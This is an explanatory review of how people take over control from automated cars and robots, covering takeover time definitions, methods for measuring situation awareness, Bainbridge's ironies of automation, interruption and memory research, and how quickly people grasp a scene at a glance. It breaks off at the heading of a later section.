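# Takeover time and situation awareness when humans assume control from automation

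## What taking over from automation involves

Automated cars, aircraft and robots can do much of their work with nobody at the controls, but all of them have limits at which a person may have to take control. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this a takeover. A takeover takes time because the person has to reach the controls and find out what is going on. People can usually reach the controls before they can make sense of the scene, and much of the research measures only how long it takes to reach the controls.

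A driver on a motorway is reading a message on a phone while the car steers and brakes for itself. A radar sensor fails. The car sounds an alert, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while the driver looks up and finds the wheel. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of most of the field's vocabulary, gives a nearly identical example. The driver has not been watching the road but has been in the car the whole time, so probably knows which road it is, roughly how fast the car was going and whether it was raining.

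Suppose an operator in an office gets an alert when a delivery robot stops on a pavement in a town the operator has never visited. The video feed shows a kerb, some legs and a dark shape in front of the wheels, but not which way the robot was heading or whether the shape has moved. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes such operators as dropping in to a scene with no prior exposure to it. A cold arrival is the short name for joining a scene with no earlier view of it and no memory of what led up to it.

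### Levels of automation and remote roles

SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation that works on any road a person could drive). At Levels 1 and 2, the system steers, controls the speed or does both, and the driver supervises it constantly. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a motorway in good weather. The driver may stop watching the road but must take over on request. A Level 4 system also works only within set conditions, but it can bring the vehicle to a safe state, typically a stop, without human help.

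Level 3 therefore lets a driver drift out of the loop, which means neither controlling the vehicle nor following its state closely enough to take control immediately. SAE International requires only that this driver be "receptive", which it distinguishes from monitoring. It compares the driver to a person who hears a fire alarm without necessarily having been listening for it. Level 3 differs from Level 2 in allowing the driver to look away. Mutzenich and colleagues class a Tesla with its self-driving option as Level 3 because the driver must be ready to take over, but Level 2 also requires this.

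A person outside the vehicle can either drive it or assist it. Remote driving means steering and controlling the speed from elsewhere in real time. Remote assistance means giving the vehicle information or advice while it keeps control of its own motion. In SAE International's example of remote assistance, a Level 4 car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over, and an assistant studies the camera images, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The assistant does not drive the car but still has to identify the object correctly. Terminology varies between sources. SAE International avoids "teleoperation" because authors use it inconsistently, and Mutzenich and colleagues use "remote assistance" mainly for breakdown calls and help for passengers, and "remote management" for advice like that in the bag example.

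The driver and the operator both lack situation awareness at the start. In the standard account, the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is in a scene, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. A driver perceives the presence and position of cars, pedestrians and signs, understands how far away they are and how the wet road affects braking, and foresees that the van ahead will pull out or that the car will reach the exit in half a minute. Nadine Sarter and David Woods objected in 1995 that "situation awareness" is just a label for a variety of mental processes. Researchers still use the three levels, partly because they make it possible to specify which part of a person's awareness is missing.

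### The steps, and the clocks that run alongside them

A takeover begins with a takeover request, the signal that a person should take control from the automation. The driver has to notice it and then disengage from any other task, both physically (putting down the phone) and mentally (no longer thinking about a half-written reply). Wintersberger, Green and Riener (2017), in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, point out that disengaging could take longer as automation improves and people eat, play games or turn their seats around. They add that some activities prevent drivers from regaining situation awareness until the activity has physically ended.

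The driver then looks at the road and, ideally, the mirrors. They work out what is happening, decide whether to brake, steer or do nothing, and act on that decision. For a while afterward, they handle the car less steadily than usual.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 experiments and matched the usual timings to these steps. Researchers time the first eye movement away from the other task, the first fixation on the road, the first glance at a side mirror, the return of the hands or feet, the first manoeuvre and, occasionally, the end of the manoeuvre. Understanding and deciding are not visible, so researchers infer them from what the eyes and hands do. The steps also overlap, as when a driver grabs the wheel while still looking at the phone.

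A remote operator has extra steps near the start of a takeover. They must accept the alert, connect to the vehicle, wait for video, and then work out where the vehicle is and which way each camera points. The video lags behind events throughout the connection. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, add that a remote driver cannot feel the car's speed, the slope of the road or the weight of a load, and may have blind spots between cameras. However, the vehicle's sensors can show things a person at the scene would miss.

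Research on takeovers mainly uses three intervals: the time available before the hazard, the time the driver takes to respond, and the time until the steering is stable again. Suppose a lane is closed ahead, and the car issues a takeover request ten seconds before it would reach the cones. The driver looks up after one second, has a hand on the wheel after two, and turns it deliberately after three. The car is in the next lane at seven seconds, but the steering remains slightly unsteady until fifteen.

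| Interval | Starts at | Ends at | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Takeover request | First deliberate control input | 3 s |
| Time budget | Takeover request | Automation stops, or the vehicle reaches the hazard | 10 s |
| Stabilisation time | First deliberate control input | Control as steady as in ordinary manual driving | 12 s |

The driver in the example acts seven seconds before the car would have hit the cones and is still unsteady five seconds after that point. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, treat the margin left after the driver acts as something to design. They define the time budget as the takeover time plus a "takeover buffer". This is hard to design because the system must set the buffer before anyone knows how long the particular driver will take.

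Older papers use the same terms with different meanings. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, reviewed more than 300 papers and traced much of the confusion to changes in usage after an influential 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues. Gold's team used "take-over time" for how much warning the driver received, now called the time budget, and "reaction time" for what is now called takeover time. The meaning of "remaining action time" has also changed. Gold's team measured it from the driver's first intervention to the limit, which gives seven seconds in the example. The later ISO scheme also subtracts the time for the manoeuvre, which gives three.

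### When does manual driving start?

ISO, the international standards organisation, tried to standardise terms in *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), technical report 21959-1. The report is informative rather than normative, so nobody has to follow it. Liang and colleagues explain that ISO 21959 measures takeover time from the request to "the start of manual driving", which researchers interpret in two ways. Some measure to the point when the driver is physically ready, with hands back on the wheel or a finger on the button that switches to manual. Others measure to the first conscious input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2° or a brake pedal pressed past 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues chose the conscious input. BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses a similar criterion, "significant intentional intervention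 by the human driver", but allows use of an override switch to count as an intervention.

Researchers who agree that takeover time ends at the driver's first input still disagree about how large that input must be. Cao and colleagues list ten end points, with steering thresholds from 0.25° to 10° and brake thresholds from 0.036% to 10%. A hand settling on the wheel could plausibly turn it 0.25°, whereas by 10° the car is already changing direction. Two experiments could therefore report different takeover times for identical behaviour, and a difference of a few tenths of a second between papers may reflect only their choice of threshold.

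A larger problem is that a person can hold and use the controls before understanding the scene, however carefully researchers set the threshold. Wintersberger and colleagues built their scheme around this problem, calling a handover "sufficient" once the driver is physically able to drive and "full" only when situation awareness is complete and the driver is fit to drive. They observe that few studies include the time needed to regain awareness. Their table shows why, as it has firm markers for the sufficient handover, such as a grasped wheel or a 2° turn, but lists "TBD" for the moment when the car's motion becomes stable.

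Some evidence suggests that drivers can be physically ready to take over without understanding the situation. Liang and colleagues cite two experiments in which the time drivers took to become physically ready hardly changed from one takeover situation to another, and they suggest that this part of the response is close to a reflex. If so, a short hands-on time is little evidence that the driver has seen the lorry in the next lane. A fast response from the remote assistant is also weak evidence of understanding, because the assistant can press "proceed" as soon as the picture appears.

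### Measuring what a person has understood

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they have to test for it. The best-known test is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the scene and asks questions that have right answers. *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021) describes a driving version in which a road video stops, the same road appears without the objects that were on it, and the driver answers questions about what was there. Good questions also cover what the scene means and what will happen next, so SAGAT can test all three levels of situation awareness.

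The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) has the strongest record of any method for measuring situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of fourteen earlier reviews, reports that SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. These percentages reflect SAGAT's sensitivity only if the expected differences existed.

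Linkov and Vanžura report objections from Paul Salmon, Joost de Winter and others that freezing the simulation interferes with the task, that questions miss awareness a person cannot put into words, and that a few stops cannot track awareness as it changes. Endsley replied that the studies she reviewed showed no harm to performance, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* counts eleven studies that looked for such harm and found none, although some of the reviews it covers still judge the method intrusive. Endsley's case seems stronger on performance in simulators. But the objection about change over time is serious for takeovers, because the whole event may last only a few seconds and a freeze ends it. *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (2021) notes that takeover researchers often prefer other methods. Results can also depend on what the screen shows during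 the freeze. In one experiment that Linkov and Vanžura cite, experienced drivers did better than novices when the screen went black, but the difference disappeared when the last image stayed up.

The Situation Present Assessment Method avoids freezing the task by asking questions while it continues and timing the answers. But people can look up the answers or put off a question until they are less busy, and the method detected expected differences in only 64% of studies.

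Other tests are narrower but use a simpler task. Researchers can show a traffic video, stop it and have the viewer redraw the scene by placing the cars on an empty road. This clearly measures awareness of position, but a viewer can place every car correctly without having noticed that one of them is closing fast. Another test uses latent hazards, which are hidden dangers with visible warning signs, such as a pedestrian who may be behind a parked van. A driver who looks towards the edge of the van in time has probably anticipated a hazard, so this is one of the few tests aimed directly at the third level of situation awareness. However, it covers only the hazards the experimenter thought to include.

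Eye tracking suits takeovers well because it runs continuously without interrupting the task. It shows where people looked, which is evidence that they perceived something but not that they understood it. Of ten studies in *Measuring Situation Awareness* that compared eye measures with SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation. Software can now estimate a driver's awareness from gaze in real time, but a program that learns to predict SAGAT answers will also miss whatever SAGAT misses.

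The easiest method is self-rating, in which people score their own awareness on a scale after the trial, most often with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. These scores mostly don't correlate with SAGAT results, but they do correlate with confidence and workload, and people whose trial ended well tend to rate themselves higher. Self-rating is therefore a poor measure of awareness, but it is useful for detecting overconfidence. Endsley has warned that low awareness combined with high confidence may be especially dangerous.

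Remote operators on public roads are harder to test than drivers in a simulator because researchers cannot pause real traffic to question them. Linkov and Vanžura would use questions only on closed circuits, asking about things a remote driver cannot feel, such as slope and speed. On open roads they recommend eye tracking and ratings by trained observers. Eye tracking measures only perception, and observers agree less about awareness than about other skills, so the methods that work on open roads are the least able to show whether the operator has understood the situation.

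## Why people lose track of a system they are not controlling

A person steering a car by hand learns about the road while steering, but when automation steers, the person has to watch the traffic deliberately to know what it is doing. Psychologists worked out many of the consequences before automated cars existed, by studying industrial plants and cockpits.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known statement of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which mostly concerns industrial process control. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Two of these tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and both become harder for someone who no longer runs the plant by hand.

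Operators lose track of a system partly because their skills fade without practice. Experienced operators move a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few adjustments, while novices overshoot and make the output swing back and forth. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice and be unable to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has gone wrong, so they require more skill than ordinary operation.

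The other reason, which affects takeover time more directly, is that operators need time to build up their knowledge of what the system is doing. Bainbridge argued that they carry in their heads the results of earlier predictions and decisions, rather than raw readings. An operator might know, for example, that a tank will fill in ten minutes and that a valve must close before then. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly, before building up this knowledge, has only minimal information to act on.

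Those fifteen to thirty minutes are a working habit, not an estimate for cars or robots. A plant can have many variables to learn, and many of them change slowly. But people come in early because current readings don't show what led up to them or what is due to happen next, and that is true of other systems too.

Bainbridge thought that operators could not keep track of an automated system simply by watching it. Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. For instance, a lane-keeping system might steer against the pull of a slowly leaking tyre, so the driver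 would feel nothing until late.

Bainbridge also concluded that if a process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For failures in between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised heavily on a simulator. A Level 3 car that gives ten seconds' warning is somewhere near the fast end of this middle range, but ordinary drivers do not get the simulator practice.

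*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies described in the original article remained. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training and procedures. Engineers use these to reduce variation in what people do, but few would work without people's ability to adapt.

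### Active and passive work

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of Bainbridge's argument in an experiment with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, did some or all of the deciding and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept beforehand.

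Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including poor vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback people received. They thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People have to work through the information to make a decision themselves, but they can approve one as soon as it looks acceptable. This would explain why people who watch a screen come away with different knowledge from people who use it, even when the screen shows the same things.

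If passivity is the cause, it should matter which part of the work the automation takes away. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) divided control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the human, the computer or both. Thirty students played a game in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes drifting towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all before they reached the centre.

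Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation handed over full manual control three times, at random moments, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the game three times and asked SAGAT questions. Students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only with carrying out actions, and they missed the most when they did everything by hand. Generating options jointly with the computer reduced the number they dealt with, possibly because it overloaded them.

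*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, only partly supports the simple theory. As the theory implies, students recovered worse from an automation failure when the automation had been carrying out actions for them. But their awareness was higher when the computer made the selection, perhaps because not having to choose left them more attention for the scene. More broadly, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the few systematic studies of the degree of automation as having somewhat mixed results. So people do not always know less when they do less. The recovery result is still discouraging for cars, because driving automation carries out the steering and braking.

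### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" in "out of the loop" probably comes from control engineering, where a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it and senses the effect. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, belonged to a working group of researchers, carmakers and officials from Europe, North America and Japan, and they found that even the group's members disagreed about what the loop was. They settled on these definitions:

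- **In the loop:** in physical control of the vehicle and monitoring the driving situation.
- **On the loop:** monitoring the situation without physical control.
- **Out of the loop:** not monitoring the situation, with or without physical control.

A daydreaming driver with both hands on the wheel is out of the loop because they are not monitoring the situation, even though there is no automation to take over from. Monitoring requires understanding how the situation will develop, so a person can look at the road and still not be on the loop. Merat and colleagues also treat being in, on or out of the loop as regions of a continuum. For example, a driver who feels an automated steering wheel push against their hands stays partly in the steering loop.

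Driving can be described as three nested loops that run at different speeds. Steering and speed control take milliseconds to seconds, manoeuvres such as lane changes take seconds to minutes, and navigation takes minutes to hours. A driver who watches a film for ten minutes still knows the route, but their knowledge of who is in the next lane may be useless after ten seconds.

Merat and colleagues left open whether a Level 3 driver can safely resume control without first spending time "on the loop", monitoring the drive without controlling the car. They also wrote that the harm automation does to drivers' ability to intervene was "commonly suggested, but currently without concrete evidence". Research has since accumulated, and *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025) covers 34 empirical studies. It sorts 23 influences on drivers' awareness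 into four groups: the system and task, the situation, the individual, and the driver's other activities.

The definitions describe a person's state at one moment and leave out how they got there. A driver reading a message and an operator who has never seen the street are both out of the loop, but the driver saw the street before looking away and can remember some of it.

### Picking up a suspended task

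Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, treat a goal as an ordinary memory whose activation fades when the person stops using it. They reject the older idea that the mind keeps its goals in a special store, stacked with the current one on top. The most active goal directs behaviour. Old goals remain in memory and compete with it, and the "interference level" is the average activation of the strongest of these competitors. When a suspended goal's activation falls below that level, the person is more likely to recall something else.

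A cue can bring a suspended goal back to mind only if the person has already linked the two, so the cue must be present both when they suspend the task and when they resume it. Suppose a driver plans to change lanes after passing a blue lorry and then picks up a phone. Seeing the lorry again should bring the plan back. If the lorry has left the motorway, the driver may have no cue for the plan. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) applies the theory to things people intend to do later, which visual cues can also bring to mind.

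The theory concerns the resumption lag, which is the time from the end of an interruption to the first action in the original task. In *Task Interruption* (2004), Altmann and Trafton measured it in 96 students playing a game that involved supplying tanks with fuel and munitions. The computer interrupted each student thirty times, each time with a 30-to-45-second task of classifying objects on a simulated radar screen. Students took 3.8 seconds on average to make their first move after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between moves in uninterrupted play.

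An alert came two, four, six or eight seconds before each interruption. During the warning, some students could still see the game and others saw a blank screen. Seeing the game reliably shortened the resumption lag only when the warning lasted eight seconds. Even this result is shaky, because it seems to come from slower resumption after a blank screen rather than faster resumption after a visible one. The effect also narrowly missed significance when Altmann and Trafton analysed all four warning times together. The evidence that interruptions delay people is much stronger than the evidence that a few seconds' preparation shortens the delay.

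The game also reappeared after each interruption almost exactly as players had left it, whereas traffic keeps moving while a driver reads. The extra 1.9 seconds is therefore roughly the time people need to find their place again when nothing has changed. Resumption lag has the same weakness as takeover time, because it ends at a mouse click and people can click before they fully understand the situation.

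Other experiments support the idea that memory fades. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) found that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. For interruptions of up to a minute, the pattern fitted a gradual decay of memory. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, found much the same with a puzzle that people solve by planning a sequence of moves. A motorway journey under automation can last far longer than a minute, and these results don't show whether the delay keeps growing or levels off.

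### Updating a picture and building one

Suppose a stopped van blocks the way and three people each receive a request to take control. One was supervising the automation, one was reading in the driver's seat, and one is a remote operator who had not been following the drive.

A supervisor who has watched effectively has a current picture of the scene and only has to decide and act. How long that takes should depend mainly on how hard the decision is and how rusty their skills are. But Bainbridge's argument gives reason to doubt that the supervisor was watching effectively after half an hour in which nothing happened, and their picture of the scene may be closer to the reader's than they think.

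A driver who looks up from a phone needs to recall their earlier picture of the road, compare it with what they see now and correct whatever has changed. According to Altmann and Trafton's theory, this should take longer after a longer or more absorbing activity, and less time if familiar cues are still in view. Finishing a half-written reply is also a recently active goal, so it should briefly compete with driving even after the driver puts the phone down.

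The operator has to work out what is happening, because they have no memory of the last minute that cues in the video could revive. They know how pavements and pedestrians generally work, which may be enough to recognise an empty bag. But a single image doesn't show what happened before it, so the operator has to watch until something moves or check another source, perhaps a log of recent changes.

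This difference leads to a testable prediction. If the automation runs for twenty minutes instead of two, the reader should take longer to recover, at least until they have nothing left to forget. The operator's recovery time should stay the same, because they saw none of that period in either case. It should depend instead on how complicated the scene is and how much history the decision requires.

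The theory therefore suggests that the supervisor will usually be fastest and the operator slowest, but only experiments with remote operators can establish by how many seconds. The order could also change. A reader who hasn't watched dense traffic for a long time may know little more than the operator about the surrounding cars, though the reader will still know the route and the weather. An operator who only has to identify a bag may not need to know what happened earlier.

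### Can an old picture be worse than none?

Someone whose knowledge of a situation is outdated may not realize it. A driver who remembers that the left lane was empty might swerve into it without looking, while someone who has not seen the road yet has to check. If this mistake happened often, that person would be safer taking over than a distracted driver, even if slower to respond.

Some research on interruptions suggests that an outdated picture of a system may leave a person worse off than a newcomer. In Altmann and Trafton's theory, old goals interfere with new ones, and a person needs time to strengthen a new goal enough to overcome them. Hodgetts and Jones found that people had more trouble resuming a puzzle when its visual cues had changed after the interruption. Their experiments show that an old picture can lose some of its value, but not that it becomes a handicap, because they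 don't show how people who already knew the puzzle would compare with newcomers.

An operator who has never seen a street will assume that it works like other streets, which can be wrong. An operator who handles one robot after another also remembers the previous scene. If old goals linger in memory, as Altmann and Trafton propose, the operator could plausibly mix up details of the last pavement with the next, particularly when the two look alike through the same kind of camera.

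The argument is more convincing when one important detail has changed, everything else looks the same and the person acts without checking. That detail can be the automation's own mode. Merat and colleagues list unnoticed mode changes among the possible consequences of vehicle automation, and a driver who remembers switching the steering assistance on may not notice that it has since switched itself off. Takeover time would not reveal this error, because a driver who relies on an outdated picture of the situation can still respond quickly. To find out how often it happens, researchers would need to show some people the scene beforehand, change one detail, and compare their mistakes and speed with those of people who had not seen it.

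## What people grasp of a scene in the first second

People can recognize a street almost as soon as it appears, even if they have never seen that particular street before. Psychologists call this general meaning the gist of a scene. In most experiments on gist, people look at photographs they have never seen, often without knowing what to expect, much like a remote operator making a cold arrival.

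### Recognising a picture from a brief view

The eyes move to a new point three or four times a second, so people get only a few views of a scene in the first second. In 1975 and 1976, Mary Potter tested how much people understand from even shorter views. She showed photographs in rapid succession and gave viewers a name to look for, such as "picnic". Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, report that viewers in those experiments could detect a picture shown for 125 milliseconds (ms). The name gave little information about the colours or shapes in the photograph, so viewers had to understand the picture to match it.

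*What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?* (Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues, 2007) credits Potter with showing that people grasp the meaning of a picture quickly but need a few hundred milliseconds to fix it in memory. An operator who flicks through six camera views in a second might therefore recognise all of them but remember very little.

In some experiments, people respond if a photograph contains an animal and do nothing if it doesn't. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) showed each photograph for only 20 ms. According to Potter and colleagues, electrical activity in the brain began to differ between photographs with and without animals about 150 ms after the picture appeared, and the fastest responses that were more accurate than chance came in under 300 ms.

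### Why exposure time is not processing time

A 20 ms flash can produce a difference in brain activity at 150 ms because the visual system keeps processing the picture after it disappears. If the screen stays blank, a trace of the image can last for another 200 to 300 ms. Experimenters cut this trace short by following the picture with a mask, another photograph or a dense pattern shown in the same place. In Potter's sequences, each photograph masked the one before it.

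*Visual word recognition* describes an experiment in which people saw two words for 17 ms, followed by masks. People could not recognise both words when the masks came after just enough time to recognise one, but they sorted both by meaning with nearly 95% accuracy when the masks came 400 ms after the words. The words were on screen equally long in both cases, so the improvement came from the extra time before the masks appeared.

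Even with a good mask, exposure time does not measure how long recognition takes. In *Four common conceptual fallacies in mapping the time course of recognition* (2011), Rufin VanRullen compares the visual system to a factory that finishes a car every minute, although each car takes much longer to build. Different stages of the visual system can work on different pictures at once. VanRullen also compares exposure time to the time a camera's shutter stays open, with a longer exposure letting in more information. If people need 50 ms more exposure for one task than for another, the first task may need more information without taking any longer.

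*The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) argued that people can categorise a scene in less than 150 ms but may need much longer to become aware of it. So a 50 ms exposure shows only how brief a view can be and still contain enough information for the task. Adding it to the time it takes to look up and move a hand does not give a takeover time.

### The dispute over 13 milliseconds

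Potter and colleagues later looked for the shortest viewing time that is still useful. In their first experiment, 32 people watched sequences of six photographs, each shown for 13, 27, 53 or 80 ms. Half of them learned the name of the target before the sequence and half afterwards. Both groups did better than chance at every duration. Knowing the name in advance helped considerably at 80 ms but not at all at 13 ms. People who said they had seen the target then had to choose between it and another photograph that fitted the same name. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

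Potter and colleagues found no sudden drop in performance below 50 ms, and they argued that a single pass of signals up through the visual system can be enough for conscious recognition. This conflicts with the widely held view that recognition requires signals to travel up and back down, which should take at least 50 ms.

A reply published in 2016 challenged the use of photographs as masks, because they often contain areas, such as open sky, that would hide very little of the picture before them. A new group of 16 people again beat chance at 13 ms when the masks were photographs. Another 16, tested with dense coloured lines as masks, did no better than chance at 13 or 27 ms but succeeded at 53 ms. The 13 ms result therefore probably depends on weak masking. This does not prove that recognition needs the return signals, because a single upward pass might also need a 53 ms view. The dispute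 hardly matters for takeovers, since a driver takes far longer than 53 ms just to look up.

### What people recognise first

Fei-Fei and colleagues showed 22 students 90 black-and-white photographs of everyday places, each for between 27 and 500 ms and followed by a mask. The students typed what they had seen in their own words, and five other people scored the descriptions. At 27 or 40 ms, the students mostly reported light, dark and simple shapes. Reports of objects and outdoor scenes caught up with reports of these features at around 50 ms, and reports of most other kinds of scene did so at 67 to 80 ms.

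Fei-Fei and colleagues used a 107 ms exposure to estimate what people perceive in a single look. At that exposure, students described city streets, offices and restaurants about as well as they did at 500 ms. They could also tell that people in a scene were playing a sport or interacting socially. They did worse with cats and dogs, and with structures such as roads and bridges. They tended to mistake indoor scenes for outdoor ones, but very rarely the other way round.

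The scoring compared each description with the best anyone managed for the same photograph. The results therefore show when a longer look stopped helping, and a high score doesn't mean the description was complete.

Greene and Oliva (2009), in *The Briefest of Glances*, asked people specific questions about briefly shown scenes. People reached 75% accuracy with exposures of 19 to 67 ms, depending on the question, and their accuracy levelled off at about 100 ms. They needed less exposure to judge a general property, such as whether a space was large or whether they could move through it, than to identify the scene as a mountain or a lake. This is encouraging for takeovers, because a driver more urgently needs to know whether there is room to move than what kind of place it is.

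However, people do not always grasp a scene's general properties first. *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* measured people's first eye movements and found that they detected animals sooner than they could tell one type of scene from another. *Actions at a glance* (Reger, Vrabie and colleagues, 2025) repeated the free-description method with 30 students and 70 photographs of people doing things. After adjusting for how difficult each picture was, it estimated that people would correctly describe the actions in half the pictures at an exposure of 61 ms, the objects at 68 ms and the scenes at 84 ms. Every photograph had a person in it, which may have drawn attention to the actions.

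Reger and colleagues also separated vague descriptions from specific ones. "Working" counted as a correct description of a man making pottery, but people needed about 100 ms to name the specific action. A driver might similarly see that somebody is standing in the road before seeing that they are directing traffic.

### Detecting a hazard and choosing a way round it

Photographs leave out movement, which is much of what makes traffic dangerous. Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards*, therefore tested people on short dashcam clips. The hazards included a moose running into the road and objects falling off a truck. MIT News' *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* describes two tests. In the first, each of the 49 participants saw a clip with a mask before and after it, then pressed a toy brake pedal if there was a hazard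 or an accelerator if there wasn't. In the second, the video stopped when the real driver began to react, and participants turned a toy wheel left or right to show which way they would steer.

The first snippet lasted 750 ms. Each correct answer shortened the next snippet and each wrong answer lengthened it, so that the experimenters could find how much video each person needed.

| Age group | Video needed to detect a hazard | Video needed to choose a direction |
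|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | 220 ms | 388 ms |
| 55 to 69 | 403 ms | 605 ms |

Both groups needed roughly 170 to 200 ms more video to choose a direction than to detect the hazard. Wolfe's explanation is that to steer, the driver has to see both that something has fallen into the lane and what surrounds it, such as a shoulder on the right and a car in the next lane. In terms of situation awareness, detecting the hazard mostly requires perception, while choosing a direction requires some understanding of how the parts of the scene relate.

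Wolfe's figures are viewing times, although the headline calls them reaction times. The experiment did not measure how long people took to look up from a phone or turn a wheel. Wolfe estimates that moving the eyes and head could add a few hundred milliseconds before the driver begins to brake or steer. Rosenberg, McGlashan and colleagues (2026), in *Ad hoc categorization of hazards is no slower than basic level categorization*, also seem to treat Wolfe's figures as reaction times. They found, as the title indicates, that people can classify something as a hazard as quickly as they can place it in an ordinary category.

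The task was also easier than a real takeover in some ways. Participants knew that many of the videos contained a hazard, and they had only two responses to choose from in each test. A driver who looks up after an alert may find nothing obviously wrong, and has to consider steering, braking, and doing nothing.

### What a quick look misses

People can recognise a busy street without noticing everyone in it. Sanocki, Islam and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid scene perception with tragic consequences*, found that observers missed pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in quick glances, especially when the traffic was crowded. Models of scene perception explain these misses as competition, in which some objects use up limited processing capacity and others never reach awareness. Clutter also made actions hard to identify in an experiment that Reger and colleagues cite. People shown line drawings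 of complex scenes identified the action on only 19% of trials at 100 ms and 46% at 300 ms.

People can also miss large changes between one view of a picture and the next, which psychologists call change blindness. Fei-Fei and colleagues, who cite Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) for this finding, suggest that it happens when the changed part has little to do with the picture's overall meaning. A motorway has the same gist whether or not there is a car in the next lane, so a driver who looks down at a phone could plausibly miss the car's arrival. Remote operators could also miss changes when they switch between cameras.

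Things that are out of place are harder to recognise. Irving Biederman's 1972 experiments showed that people have more trouble recognising objects in a jumbled picture than in a coherent one. Boyce and colleagues found in 1989 that people also have more trouble recognising a briefly flashed object against a background where it doesn't belong. This is a concern for takeovers because a hazard is often something that doesn't belong, such as a sofa on a motorway. But the people in Wolfe's experiment coped with overturned lorries and sheets of ice flying off car roofs, so an odd object in an otherwise normal road scene may not be much harder to recognise.

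People also take longer to identify an object the further it is turned from its usual orientation. *An analysis of visual masking, with a defense of ‘Stopped Processing’* describes a disagreement over whether people have to mentally rotate the object before they can recognise it, or whether they recognise it straight away and then double-check which way up it is. The delay before they answer is the same under either theory.

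Viewers of dashcam videos also took longer to respond to hazards when the picture was blurry. Losing colour seems to matter less, since the photographs that Fei-Fei's students described so well were all black and white.

### What gist won't supply when a robot fails

None of these experiments used pictures from a robot's camera, so we can only infer how their results apply to robots. Their photographs mostly showed recognisable places or activities from ordinary viewpoints, and the dashcams faced forward along a road. A robot that has failed may send back very different pictures.

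Suppose a robot arm gets stuck while lifting a cup out of a sink, and the operator sees the view from a camera on its wrist. The cup and one metal finger fill most of the picture. The operator may recognise the cup at once but can't see the arm's position, what is behind the cup, or the layout that would identify the room. A longer look lets in more of the picture's information, as in VanRullen's comparison with a camera shutter, but it can't reveal what the picture doesn't contain. If the wrist has turned, the operator also can't assume that left in the picture is left for the arm.

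The view from a fallen robot might show a corridor turned on its side, with floor filling half the picture. The operator will probably still recognise a corridor, perhaps after a short delay, but a quick impression that the way ahead is clear doesn't help if the robot can't stand. Experiments on rotated objects mostly test whether people can identify the object, whereas the operator needs to know which way up the robot is, which side it is lying on and whether one of its arms is trapped underneath.

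The gist of a scene is also unlikely to show why the robot failed. The cause may be a small detail, such as a cable around a wheel, that is easy to miss in a cluttered picture.

A first look may still be enough for the operator to decide to keep the robot still while working out the rest of the scene. People quickly recognise other people, even in a scene they have never encountered, so the operator could probably notice someone in plain view beside the robot within the first second.

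## What viewers learn of traffic in one to twenty seconds

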